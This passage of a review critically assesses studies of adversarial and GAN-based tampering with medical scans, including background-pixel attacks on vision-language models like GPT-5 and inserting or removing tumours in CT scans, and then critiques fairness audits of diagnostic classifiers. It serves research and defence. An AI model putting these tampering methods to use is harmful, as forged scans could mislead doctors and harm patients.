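Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, attacked a classifier that detects tumour cells in small images of breast tissue. The classifier had an AUC of 0.96, but projected gradient descent made it err every time, even with the smallest possible change in pixel value. They also showed one pathologist 20 tumour images and their altered versions, in two sets, without the correct labels. The pathologist found tumour in 17 and 18 of the 20 originals, and in 18 of the 20 altered images both times. The classifier labelled all the originals correctly and all the altered versions incorrectly.

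The noise therefore did not noticeably hide tumours from the pathologist. But every image contained tumour, so the test can't show whether noise makes healthy tissue look cancerous. The sample was also small. If the noise misled the pathologist on 5% of images, a sample of 20 would include none of them more than a third of the time.

The diffusion attack by Pal and colleagues is harder to classify because it rebuilds the whole chest X-ray. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in a test for atelectasis alone, and for 73.8% in the test for 15 diseases. An independent 2% chance of a changed reading for each of the 15 diseases would be enough to produce the lower figure, so it doesn't necessarily mean that those images were altered more heavily. Some readings may also have changed because doctors don't always read the same X-ray the same way twice. Pal and colleagues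 don't describe a repeat reading of unaltered X-rays, which would show how often this happens.

In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in writing, rather than ordinary classifiers. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack changes background pixels by up to 16/255 and leaves the diagnostically important region unchanged. Three medical interns, working under a senior expert, rated the image quality of 30 cases for each type of scan on a five-point scale. A 3 meant that the changes were noticeable but the image was still interpretable, and a 5 meant that the image was indistinguishable from the original. The average was 3.5, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the changes as imperceptible.

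The interns also rated how misleading the models' answers were. The average rating was 3.94, where 5 meant likely to cause a serious diagnostic error. The interns did not diagnose the altered images, so the study doesn't show whether the alterations would mislead a doctor who looked at the scan.

### Tumours added and removed

In *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018) trained a GAN to make healthy mammograms look cancerous and cancerous ones look healthy. Three radiologists rated how likely each image was to show cancer and judged whether a computer had modified it. The researchers treated the original image's diagnosis as the correct answer. They did not attack a classifier. The table gives the range of AUCs across the three radiologists.

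| Task | 256 by 256 pixels | 512 by 408 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cancer, original images | 0.67–0.85 | 0.77–0.84 |
| Finding cancer, altered images | 0.63–0.77 | 0.59–0.69 |
| Telling altered images from originals | 0.48–0.66 | 0.92–0.97 |

At the lower resolution, only one radiologist became worse at finding cancer, and that drop could have been due to chance. At the higher resolution, the GAN left visible artefacts, and the radiologists knew roughly what to look for. They could usually tell which images were altered but still did worse at finding cancer, because they couldn't tell what the images had shown before. In a hospital, a radiologist who recognised an altered image could still order a new one.

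In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) produced far more convincing edits to lung CT scans. Their software cuts a small block out of the scan, blanks the middle and has a GAN fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. A GAN trained on nodules at least 10 mm across fills the gap with a nodule. Another, trained on tiny benign nodules, fills it with healthy-looking tissue. The software then adds noise to hide the blur left by resizing.

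Three radiologists read 80 scans without knowing that researchers had altered 60 of them. On the 20 unaltered scans, 59 of their 60 diagnoses were correct. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with inserted nodules and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with nodules removed. They thought about a third of the inserted cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one radiologist reported anything odd, which was some noise where a nodule had been removed.

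Mirsky and colleagues also tested a lung cancer screening model that had won a million-dollar competition. The model diagnosed cancer in all 30 patients whose scans had nodules added, and missed it in 26 of the 30 whose scans had nodules removed. They write that the attack fooled the model completely, but by their own count the model still found cancer in the other four.

The team then told the radiologists about the attack and had them read 20 more scans. The paper's introduction reports that 60% of insertions and 87% of removals still succeeded, but its results section reports 70% and 90%. With three readers and five scans of each kind, ten percentage points amount to one or two readings. Both sets of figures suggest that the warning helped more against inserted cancers than against removed ones, perhaps because an inserted nodule gives the radiologist something to inspect.

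Simpler forgeries are easier to spot. When the software pasted ready-made tumours into ten scans without adapting them to the surrounding tissue, one of the radiologists called all ten fake, but also called three of ten real ones fake.

### Five radiologists and a training session

Zhou and colleagues tested a diagnostic model and radiologists on edited mammograms from the same collection. They used 4,346 images from 1,284 women in Pittsburgh, 366 of whom had cancer. One GAN inserted signs of cancer and another removed them. The model classified 363 test images correctly before the edits and misclassified 251 of them (69.1%) afterward. These were 42 of the 44 images with signs of cancer removed and 209 of the 319 with signs inserted.

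Zhou and colleagues labelled each edited image with the diagnosis it was meant to show. The model's AUC was 0.94 on these images and 0.82 on the real ones, so it separated fake cancers from fake healthy breasts better than it separated real cancers from real healthy breasts. The GANs were trained against a network of the same design as the model, so their edits may be unusually easy for it to classify. The team tested no other diagnostic model.

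Five breast radiologists then took part in five sessions to test whether they could tell real images from fake ones. In the first, they looked at 100 images that they knew were real. In the second, they looked at 100 more real images without being told that these were real. In the third, they judged 436 images, half of them edited. The fourth was a training session with 100 examples, each showing a real image, its edited version and the difference between the two. In the fifth, they judged 440 new images, again half of them edited.

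| Reader (years of experience) | Edited images identified, before training | After training | Real images recognised, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

On average, the radiologists identified 46% of the edited images before training and 49% after it, but their recognition of real images fell from 83% to 78%. Only Reader 3 clearly improved. Reader 2 caught more edited images but also called 51% of the real ones fake, up from 35%, so this reader had become more suspicious but no better at telling them apart. The results show no overall benefit from the training, although Zhou and colleagues call it promising. The training consisted only of example images without explanation, and better teaching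 might do more.

Another reason to report false alarm rates alongside detection rates is that three readers called at least 40% of the images fake in the second session, when every image was real. The readers also made no diagnoses, so the study didn't measure how often the edits would have misled them about cancer.

### Readers without a warning

A larger study, led by Mickael Tordjman, tested whether radiologists notice fakes when nobody has told them to look. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), 17 radiologists in six countries viewed 264 X-rays. Half were real, and AI models had generated the rest from scratch. The researchers did not alter any patient's image or attack a classifier, so the results are more relevant to replaced X-rays than to altered ones.

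In the first round, the radiologists diagnosed 154 X-rays and rated their quality without knowing the purpose of the study. The press release gives a spontaneous detection rate of 41%. This is a share of the radiologists (seven of 17), not of the images, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. The other ten saw 77 X-rays made by ChatGPT and did not spontaneously report that any were artificial.

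Once they knew about the fakes, the radiologists judged 75% of this set correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92% and did not depend on years of experience. Studies that tell doctors to look for fakes therefore probably overstate how often doctors would notice them in ordinary work.

### Similarity scores

Reader studies take up doctors' time, so researchers often rely on computed scores. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) reviewed 160 studies of synthetic medical images meant for developing algorithms, not for attacks. Of these, 101 reported an automated quality score and 50 had evidence from human readers.

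A common score is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images one small window at a time:

SSIM = (2 m₁ m₂ + c₁)(2k + c₂) / [(m₁² + m₂² + c₁)(v₁ + v₂ + c₂)]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average brightness of the window in each image, v₁ and v₂ are the variances, k is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

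Because SSIM is an average, a harmless change can score worse than a dangerous one. If brightness varies within each window with a standard deviation of 20 grey levels, and someone adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10, the SSIM falls to about 0.90, though a doctor could probably still read the image. If an attacker instead erases a nodule by repainting a 40-pixel-wide square in a 512-by-512-pixel CT slice, the SSIM for the whole slice would be about 0.99, even if it fell to zero inside the square.

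Pal and colleagues report an average structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.908 across their two tests, but the clinician's reading changed for 4.1% of images in one test and 26.2% in the other. They acknowledge that such scores can't show whether an image has kept its diagnostic content.

Researchers also choose their own cut-offs for what counts as imperceptible. *Securing the Diagnosis of Medical Imaging* (2024) used a perturbation of 0.02 for radiology, eye and pathology images, although it was already apparent in the radiology images and nearly undetectable in the other two types.

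Ghosh and colleagues used a different score, which compares the features that a medical image model extracts from the original and altered images. Their attack scored 0.85, and two rival attacks scored 0.75 and 0.59. The interns rated the quality of the images 3.5, 3.1 and 1.5 respectively, which matches the order of the scores. But the score can't show when a change becomes invisible, and the interns' average rating of 3.5 suggests that changes were still visible at 0.85.

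### Test conditions and hospital conditions

All of these studies except Tordjman's used between one and five readers. With so few readers, the detection rate can depend heavily on who they are. In Zhou's study, it was 29% for Reader 1 and 71% for Reader 4.

Fakes also made up half to three quarters of the images in the main tests, far more than they would in a hospital. In practice, false alarms would far outnumber fakes, as with automatic detectors. Even Reader 4, the most accurate of Zhou's five readers, called about 6% of real images fake before training.

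None of the tests reproduced a normal working day, and it is hard to say which way this biases the results. Zhou's readers judged the 436 images in 51 to 136 minutes, or about 7 to 19 seconds per image, and had nothing else to do. A busy radiologist might miss more. But radiologists normally have the patient's history and earlier scans, which could expose a tumour that has suddenly appeared or vanished. The studies that asked for a diagnosis don't describe showing readers the classifier's answer, so they can't show whether a confident wrong answer would sway a doctor who would otherwise have been right.

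In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, ten radiologists diagnosed the same 720 mammography exams, with each exam blurred to a different degree for each radiologist. Only 62 of the 1,440 breasts had cancer, which is closer to ordinary practice than a test set in which half the images are positive. Blurring is not an attack, but future studies could use the same design with adversarially altered images.

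Hospitals can detect tampering without relying on doctors to notice it. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that the scanner attach a digital signature to each scan, a code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. This would expose both noise and anatomical edits, if the scan is altered after signing and the viewing software checks the signature. The standard file format for medical images already supports signatures, but in 2019 the team had not seen a hospital archive that used them. With one hospital's permission, they took 30 seconds to hide a small computer between a CT scanner and the archive, and found that scans crossed the network unencrypted.

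## Audits of error rates across patient groups

A classifier can miss more disease in one group of patients than in another even when nobody has tampered with the images. Researchers look for such differences with retrospective audits, in which they run the classifier on old images that are already labeled.

Auditors train a classifier or obtain an existing one, then test it on images from patients who were not in the training data. They set an operating threshold, group the predictions by patients' sex, age, race or insurance, and compare error rates between groups. Many audits also compare combinations of these traits, such as Black women, or people under 20 with Medicaid (US public insurance for people on low incomes).

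### Sex balance in the training data

A classifier may perform badly on a group because it saw too few of that group's members during training. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained networks on NIH chest X-rays with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images from women, then measured the AUC separately for men and women. The male and female images included equal numbers of cases of each disease, so prevalence could not explain a difference in AUC. The team repeated the experiment with 20 random splits and confirmed on CheXpert, and with two other network designs, that AUC was lower for the underrepresented sex.

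Networks trained only on men had a lower AUC on women, and networks trained only on women had a lower AUC on men. Even when one sex supplied 25% of the images, its average AUC was significantly lower than after balanced training. Networks trained on half men and half women did about as well on each sex as networks trained on that sex alone. The 20 splits drew on the same pool of patients, so the significance tests probably overstate the certainty. The team reported only AUCs, which don't show how many more patients a hospital would miss at a given threshold.

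### Underdiagnosis in chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, measured the underdiagnosis rate, which they defined as the share of images with disease that the model labels "no finding". They trained the same type of network on each of three chest X-ray collections and on all three combined. They used one threshold for all patient groups, chosen to maximise the F1 score for the "no finding" label.

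| Data | Test images | Women's share of the dataset | Sex with the higher underdiagnosis rate | Age group with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 36,421 | 48% | Women | 0–20 |
| CheXpert | 22,274 | 41% | Women | 20–40 |
| NIH | 6,373 | 44% | Men | Over 80 |
| All three | 65,068 | 45% | Women | 0–20 |

Data on race and insurance were also available for MIMIC-CXR. Black, Hispanic and Medicaid patients had higher underdiagnosis rates than other groups, and the rates were often higher still for patients who belonged to two affected groups. Hispanic women, for instance, had a higher rate than white women.

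A shortage of women in the training data can't explain much of women's higher error rate, because women supplied nearly half of the MIMIC-CXR images. In the NIH data, men had the higher error rate even though they were the majority. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying, and that the dataset's labels come from different software. Only about 1% of the NIH images show people over 80, so the result for that age group is weak.

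Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that groups with more false "no finding" results had fewer false positives for disease. They took this as evidence of selective underdiagnosis, because a model that was simply worse on those groups would make both errors more often. If a hospital used such a model to decide whose X-ray a doctor reads first, sick patients in these groups would wait longer.

### Labels, prevalence and one shared threshold

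In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that the audit can't establish that the models are biased, because the data themselves could produce the same gaps in several ways. They do not claim that the models are fair.

Using the same threshold for every group can produce unequal error rates. Suppose "no finding" scores for sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.87 in both groups. In group A, the threshold labels 20% of sick patients (the false-positive rate) and 77% of healthy patients (the true-positive rate) "no finding". If every score in group B is a fifth of a standard deviation higher, those rates rise to 26% and 83%. The model separates sick from healthy patients equally well in both groups, but in group B it misses more disease and wrongly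 reports disease in fewer healthy patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues interpret this pattern as selective underdiagnosis.

Differences in prevalence can cause such a shift, even though they don't directly change the two error rates, each of which counts only sick or only healthy patients. A network that learns to estimate probabilities tends to give higher "no finding" scores to people who look young on the X-ray, because a larger share of them are healthy. Bernhardt and colleagues report that in CheXpert, 21% of Black women under 40 have the "no finding" label, compared with 9% of those over 40. If the network in the example made full use of that difference, its false-positive rate would be 41% in the younger group and 20% in the older one.

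Wrong labels are harder to deal with because they can hide a model's bias or make a fair model look biased. Suppose a group has 100 sick and 100 healthy patients, and doctors wrote "no finding" for 20 of the sick ones. A model that has learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes misses those 20 patients, but an audit based on the doctors' reports counts its answers as correct. A perfect model recognises all 100 sick patients, and the same audit counts 20 of them as false positives. Bernhardt and colleagues add that random splitting puts the same errors into the training and test labels. Trusting the measured gap means assuming that the test labels are right, but then the training labels are right too, and the model can't have learned the bias from them.

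CheXpert's labels are noisy. Its "no finding" label had an F1 score of only 0.76 when compared with radiologists' annotations. In a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) argue that the audit did not account for confounding factors.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a formal reply, but they had already addressed labels, prevalence and thresholds in their original paper. They accept that the labels may contain doctors' biases, and they warn that nobody had tested the labelling software separately for each group. They see this as a reason for more concern, because a model could repeat the doctors' errors and add its own. They also argue that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even where prevalence differs, because patients whom the model misses are at a disadvantage whatever the reason.

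Setting a separate decision threshold for each patient group could easily equalise underdiagnosis, but the hospital would have to know each patient's group, and the gap between groups in false positives could become large. Equalising both error rates may require making predictions worse for some groups. Small groups defined by more than one characteristic also have too few patients to set a reliable threshold.

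A real gap in error rates matters to a hospital deciding whether to use a model as it stands, whatever the cause, so the strongest part of the critique concerns the labels. Biased labels could exaggerate the gap, but they could also hide underdiagnosis and make the measured gap smaller than the true one. The cause matters more to a developer because a new threshold can correct a shift in scores, whereas Bernhardt and colleagues see relabelling the images as the best and perhaps only remedy for biased labels.

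### Matching the groups by age

Glocker, Jones and colleagues tested part of this explanation in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023). They trained networks on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and set each threshold to give a false-positive rate of 20% over all patients. Then they resampled the test images so that the racial groups had equal sizes, similar ages and the same disease prevalence.

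| Error rate and dataset | Test set | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding", false-positive rate, CheXpert | Original | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| | Resampled | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "No finding", false-positive rate, MIMIC-CXR | Original | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| | Resampled | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Pleural effusion, true-positive rate, CheXpert | Original | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
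| | Resampled | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Pleural effusion, true-positive rate, MIMIC-CXR | Original | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| | Resampled | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The "no finding" gap disappeared on CheXpert and mostly closed on MIMIC-CXR. Matching for age probably caused most of this change, because changing the numbers of sick and healthy patients doesn't by itself change either error rate at a fixed threshold. Black patients in CheXpert were five to eight years younger on average than the others. Although this age difference accounts for the gap, the same model will still miss disease more often in a hospital's Black patients if they are younger than its white patients.

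The gap for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) remained. On the resampled CheXpert images, the AUC was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for white patients, so the model was slightly worse at distinguishing Black patients with effusion from those without it. On MIMIC-CXR, the AUC was 0.90 for Black patients and 0.89 for white patients, which suggests the gap there comes from the decision threshold. Label errors, which resampling can't correct, could also contribute to both gaps.

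Glocker and colleagues also tested each network on the other dataset and found similar gaps. They concluded that the make-up of the test sets was a more likely cause than bias in the models. But similar software extracted the labels in both datasets from radiologists' reports, so both sets of labels could contain the same errors.

### Recognising race from an image

A network that can predict a patient's race from an image could use race as a shortcut to a diagnosis. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally assume do not reveal it. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms, including tests on data from other hospitals.

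The researchers then tried to find out what the networks were using to recognise race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses in MIMIC-CXR with at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Removing information about bone density or hiding any one part of the X-ray had little effect. In most cases, a ninth of the image was nearly as informative as the whole. Networks could also recognise race in images so heavily filtered that people could see no anatomy. The team found no single feature that explained the results.

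All this shows that the information is in the image, but not that a disease classifier uses it. One common test freezes a trained disease classifier and retrains only its last layer to predict race. If that works, the classifier's internal features must contain information about race. Glocker and colleagues applied the test to several networks and got these AUCs for recognising Black patients in CheXpert:

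| What the network had learned before the test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Disease, from X-rays of all patients | 0.78 |
| Disease, from X-rays of white patients only | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random parameters) | 0.67 |

A network that had never seen an X-ray produced features that predicted race as well as the disease classifier's did, so successful prediction is weak evidence of what the classifier learned from its training. When Glocker and colleagues examined the classifier's features directly, they saw no obvious separation by race along the direction that distinguished sick from healthy patients. Statistical tests showed slightly different pleural effusion scores for Black patients. The team found no strong evidence that the classifier used race, but noted that visual inspection could miss weak links.

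An accurate classifier's diagnoses may also reveal a patient's group. For example, breast cancer is much more common in women, so a correct diagnosis is a clue to the patient's sex. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* They conclude that hiding group membership is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, and that audits should compare performance across groups.

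Other researchers see a closer link between the encoding of demographic traits and unequal errors. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that classifiers for X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images all encode these traits, and argues that this leads to fairness gaps. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes checking this more directly by measuring whether the gap grows as the encoding gets stronger, and does so for chest X-rays and skin images.

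### Skin tone

Auditors often lack a reliable record of skin tone, even when they have photographs. Even the Fitzpatrick 17k dataset, which labels skin type on a six-step scale from very light to very dark, relies on the judgement of non-experts. Lighting can make the same skin look lighter or darker, so some images end up in the wrong group.

Mistakes in assigning photographs to skin-type groups usually make the measured gap in error rates smaller than the true one. If 15% of the photographs in each of two equally large groups belong in the other group, and these mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's errors, a true gap of 0.10 appears as 0.07. Auditors can also mistake an effect of disease for an effect of skin tone if the darker-skinned patients in the collection have different conditions, or more advanced ones. To separate the two effects, auditors need to compare similar cases across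 skin types, which leaves fewer images in each comparison.

### Chance differences

Even a perfectly fair classifier will show a gap in an audit, because each group's error rate comes from a limited number of patients. If a group has n sick patients and the classifier finds a share r of them, the standard error and the approximate 95% interval are

SE = √(r × (1 − r) / n)

r ± 1.96 × SE

With 50 sick patients and a true-positive rate of 0.80, the standard error is 0.057 and the interval is 0.69 to 0.91. If two such groups have the same true rate, the gap between them still averages 1.13 × SE, or about 0.06. It will be 0.10 or more in about a quarter of audits. Comparing more groups and reporting the largest gap makes this worse:

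| Sick patients per group | 95% interval for a rate of 0.80 | Average gap, two equal groups | Average largest gap, six equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.69–0.91 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.74–0.86 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.78–0.82 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

An audit needs many patients to detect real differences in error rates between groups. It needs about 1,100 patients with the disease in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true-positive rates of 0.80 and 0.75.

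Groups defined by several traits at once can be small even in a very large dataset. In MIMIC-CXR, 2.2% of images are of patients aged 20 or under, 6.4% of those with a recorded race are of Hispanic patients, and 9.0% of those with a recorded insurance type are of Medicaid patients. If these traits were unrelated, the 36,421 test images would include about 800 of patients aged 20 or under. About 50 of those 800 would be of Hispanic patients, and about five of those 50 would be of patients with Medicaid. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left out groups with 15 members or fewer, but even with 16 sick patients, a true-positive rate of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.20 either way.

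A published confidence interval may not include the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited sample of patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained each model five times and calculated intervals from the differences between the five versions. All five were tested on the same patients, so the intervals show how much the result depends on the random start of training, but not how much it would vary with a different sample of patients.

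Several images from one patient also give less information than the same number of images from different patients. Glocker and colleagues give an interval of 0.68 to 0.74 for the true-positive rate for pleural effusion in Black patients on CheXpert. That interval is as wide as it would be if all 897 positive images were independent, but the whole Black test group had only 879 patients. If each patient had three images and the errors on them had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would be about 1.4 times as wide, or 0.67 to 0.75.

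Their resampled intervals are even less reliable. For "no finding" in Black patients on CheXpert, resampling narrowed the interval for the true-positive rate from 0.80–0.88 to 0.80–0.82. But it drew repeatedly from the same 312 positive images, so it can't have added that much precision.

Newer audits deal with some of these problems. Askari and Golnari fixed their thresholds on validation images and left a disease out of a group's average miss rate if the group had fewer than 20 images positive for that disease. They calculated intervals by resampling whole patients instead of single images. The minimum of 20 is still low, but averaging over several diseases reduces the noise.

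### Foundation models

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) audited CheXzero in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. CheXzero was trained on MIMIC-CXR images and their written reports, without disease labels. To check for pneumonia, it compares the X-ray with a sentence saying that the patient has pneumonia and another saying that the patient doesn't.

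On 666 CheXpert images labelled by radiologists, CheXzero was about as accurate as, or more accurate than, three other radiologists for three findings. For example, its AUC for a widened central chest was 0.917. But its miss rates differed more between patient groups than the radiologists' did. Chance may explain part of this gap, because Yang and colleagues averaged the three radiologists' results, which reduces some of the random variation that remains in a single model's results.

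On MIMIC-CXR, women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 had the highest underdiagnosis rates. The rate differed by around 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari's audit found the same pattern, and differences in prevalence between age groups could again explain part of it. Yang and colleagues report group sizes that match the full dataset, so this part of the audit apparently included images CheXzero was trained on.

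The team next examined 48 findings in PadChest. The largest gap between men and women was 24.1 percentage points, for multiple nodules, with a reported 95% interval of 22.5 to 26.0. That interval is far too narrow for a finding that appeared in only 102 images. If half of those images were of women, and the miss rates were 50% and 26%, the interval would run from about 6 to 42. Chance has probably also inflated this gap, because it was the largest of 48.

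Of the 48 findings, 31 had a gap of more than 5 points between the sexes. For the rarest findings, with about 50 cases in each sex, chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time. The age gap for tracheostomy tubes (breathing tubes in the neck) was 100 points, so CheXzero found every tube in one age group and none in the other. Yang and colleagues required more than 100 cases of each finding in total but set no minimum for each group, so one age group may have had very few. Their P values, some below 10⁻²⁰⁰ from 666 images, are also implausible. Such values can arise when a test treats resamples of the same data as new patients.

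CheXzero's age gaps were above 20 points for 45 of the 48 findings, which would be hard to explain by chance unless most of the age groups were very small. The audit's problems therefore do not show that CheXzero is fair, but the audit gives a poor estimate of any particular gap.

On MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero had smaller gaps between patient groups than an ordinary network of similar accuracy, but its gaps were generally larger on the other four datasets.

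An earlier audit by Glocker, Jones and colleagues, *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), compared a different foundation model with an ordinary network on 127,118 CheXpert images. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, gives what appear to be the audit's results. Relative to the average across groups, the Youden index was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women on "no finding" and 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients on pleural effusion. If the average index was 0.55, an 11% drop would be about 0.06.

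### Products in use

Studies of products in clinics often report no significant difference between groups, but many are too small to find one. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) describes three trials of AEYE-DS, a commercial system that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. In the first trial, sensitivity was 93% (interval 83% to 97%), and sex, race and age had no significant effect on it.

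Those figures correspond to 53 detected cases out of 57. Suppose about half of the 57 were women and all four missed cases were women. Sensitivity would then be 100% for men and about 86% for women, but the difference would still not be significant in a standard exact test (P = 0.11). The trial therefore had almost no chance of detecting a difference in sensitivity between the sexes.

*Evaluating sex bias in artificial intelligence-based echocardiographic analysis* (2026) audited software that measures the heart on ultrasound. Five of the seven measurements showed no significant difference in error between men and women. Of the other two, one had larger errors in men and the other in women. Seven tests at the usual 5% level have roughly a 30% chance of producing at least one false alarm if the tests are independent, so these two differences are weak evidence of bias.

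Error rates also leave out patients for whom the software gives no result. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (2026), another system for diabetic eye disease gave a result for only 555 of 875 patients. Staff could not obtain an image for 92 patients, and the software could not analyse the images of another 228. If the system found 90% of cases among the patients it could assess, and the disease was equally common among the others, it would find only 57% of all cases. A clinic can send patients without a result to an eye doctor, but that takes time and some may not go.

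Patients without a result can also differ from the rest. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026) tested an AI camera in Liberia. The 159 people with no usable image of either eye averaged 51 years old, compared with 43 for the people in the accuracy analysis. Of the 80 people with known diabetes, 28 (35%) had no usable image, compared with about 10% of everyone else. An audit that compared error rates only among people with usable images would miss this difference, even though people with diabetes most need the test.

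## Experiments on narrowing the gaps, and tests at other hospitals

Developers who find a gap in an audit can try to close it by changing the training data, the training objective, the network's internal features or the operating threshold. Several of these methods narrow the equalised-odds gap among patients from the training hospital. There is much less evidence that they help the patients who were worse off, or that a gap closed at one hospital stays closed at another.

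### How the interventions work

The simplest method is rebalancing, which means showing the network some images more often than others. If group A supplies 90% of the images and group B 10%, the software picks each group B image nine times as often, so both groups count equally. This can help if the network has learned too little from group B's images, but it repeats the same patients instead of adding new ones.

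Group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, concentrates on whichever group has the highest error. It looks for

min over θ of [ max over groups g of L_g(θ) ]

where θ stands for the network's parameters and L_g is the average error in group g. After each training step, the software multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × L_g), with η a small constant, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If η is 0.1 and the errors stay at 0.3 in group A and 0.5 in group B, group B counts 7.4 times as much as group A after 100 steps.

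Developers can also penalise the gap itself:

total error = diagnostic error + λ × gap

A larger λ puts more weight on equality. The software can't use the gap in calls directly, because a tiny change in the parameters usually flips no calls and so gives no gradient. A method called MeanMatch instead penalises the difference between the average score of a group's sick patients and that of all sick patients, and does the same for healthy patients.

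To remove demographic information, developers train a second network to guess the patient's group from the classifier's internal features. They adjust those features so that the classifier still recognises disease but the second network can no longer guess the group.

A hospital can also set a separate threshold for each group without changing the network. This works well if the classifier ranks patients equally well in both groups and only the scores have shifted. But suppose the AUC is 0.90 in group A and 0.80 in group B, with scores that follow bell curves of equal width. At a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups, the classifier finds 70% of sick patients in group A and 46% in group B. No pair of thresholds makes both error rates equal unless the classifier flags everyone or no one, so the hospital could equalize them only by making the classifier worse for group A.

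### Trials against ordinary training

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, compared ordinary training with nine alternatives, including rebalancing, GroupDRO, adversarial removal and MeanMatch, on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The tasks were to recognise X-rays with no finding, a pneumothorax or a fracture. None of the others did significantly better than rebalancing for the worst-off group on any measure, though rebalancing sometimes beat ordinary training.

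They left separate thresholds to future work, but they raised an objection that applies to such thresholds. Doctors often act on a fixed level of risk. If a guideline recommends follow-up above a 10% risk, separate thresholds might mean that patients in group A are sent for follow-up at 14% and patients in group B at 7%. Training for equalised odds can have the same effect without anyone noticing, because it distorts the scores.

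Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) ran a much broader comparison in *MEDFAIR*. They used ordinary training and ten other methods to train over 7,000 networks on ten datasets of X-rays, skin images, retinal images, CT and MRI. They ranked the methods on each combination of dataset and patient trait and averaged the ranks. No method ranked significantly above ordinary training on overall AUC, the worst-off group's AUC or the AUC gap between groups.

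That result is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems. With eleven methods compared across 20 combinations of dataset and trait, a difference in rank has to be about 3.4 places to count as significant. A method that usually ranked two or three places above ordinary training would therefore appear to be no better. Some of the datasets are also tiny, and the smallest has only 110 brain scans. SWAD, which ranked first for overall and worst-group AUC, averages the network's parameters over many training steps and doesn't use information about patient groups. It improved results for all groups but sometimes widened the gap between them.

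Zong and colleagues did find one easy improvement. Developers usually train many versions of a network and keep the one with the best overall AUC. When the researchers instead prioritized the worst-off group's AUC in choosing a version, that group did significantly better, without a significant loss of overall AUC.

Masroor, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Distillation*, dispute the idea that special methods for narrowing gaps bring little benefit. They train a shared network, fit a separate final layer for each group, and then train one common final layer to imitate the group-specific ones. They report higher AUCs overall and within groups, and smaller gaps between groups, on five of the ten datasets in MEDFAIR. Five datasets are few for a general claim, and they split every trait into only two groups, which can hide differences within each group.

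These comparisons rely mainly on AUC, so methods that left the AUC gap unchanged may still have changed the equalised-odds gap a great deal.

### Equality by making results worse

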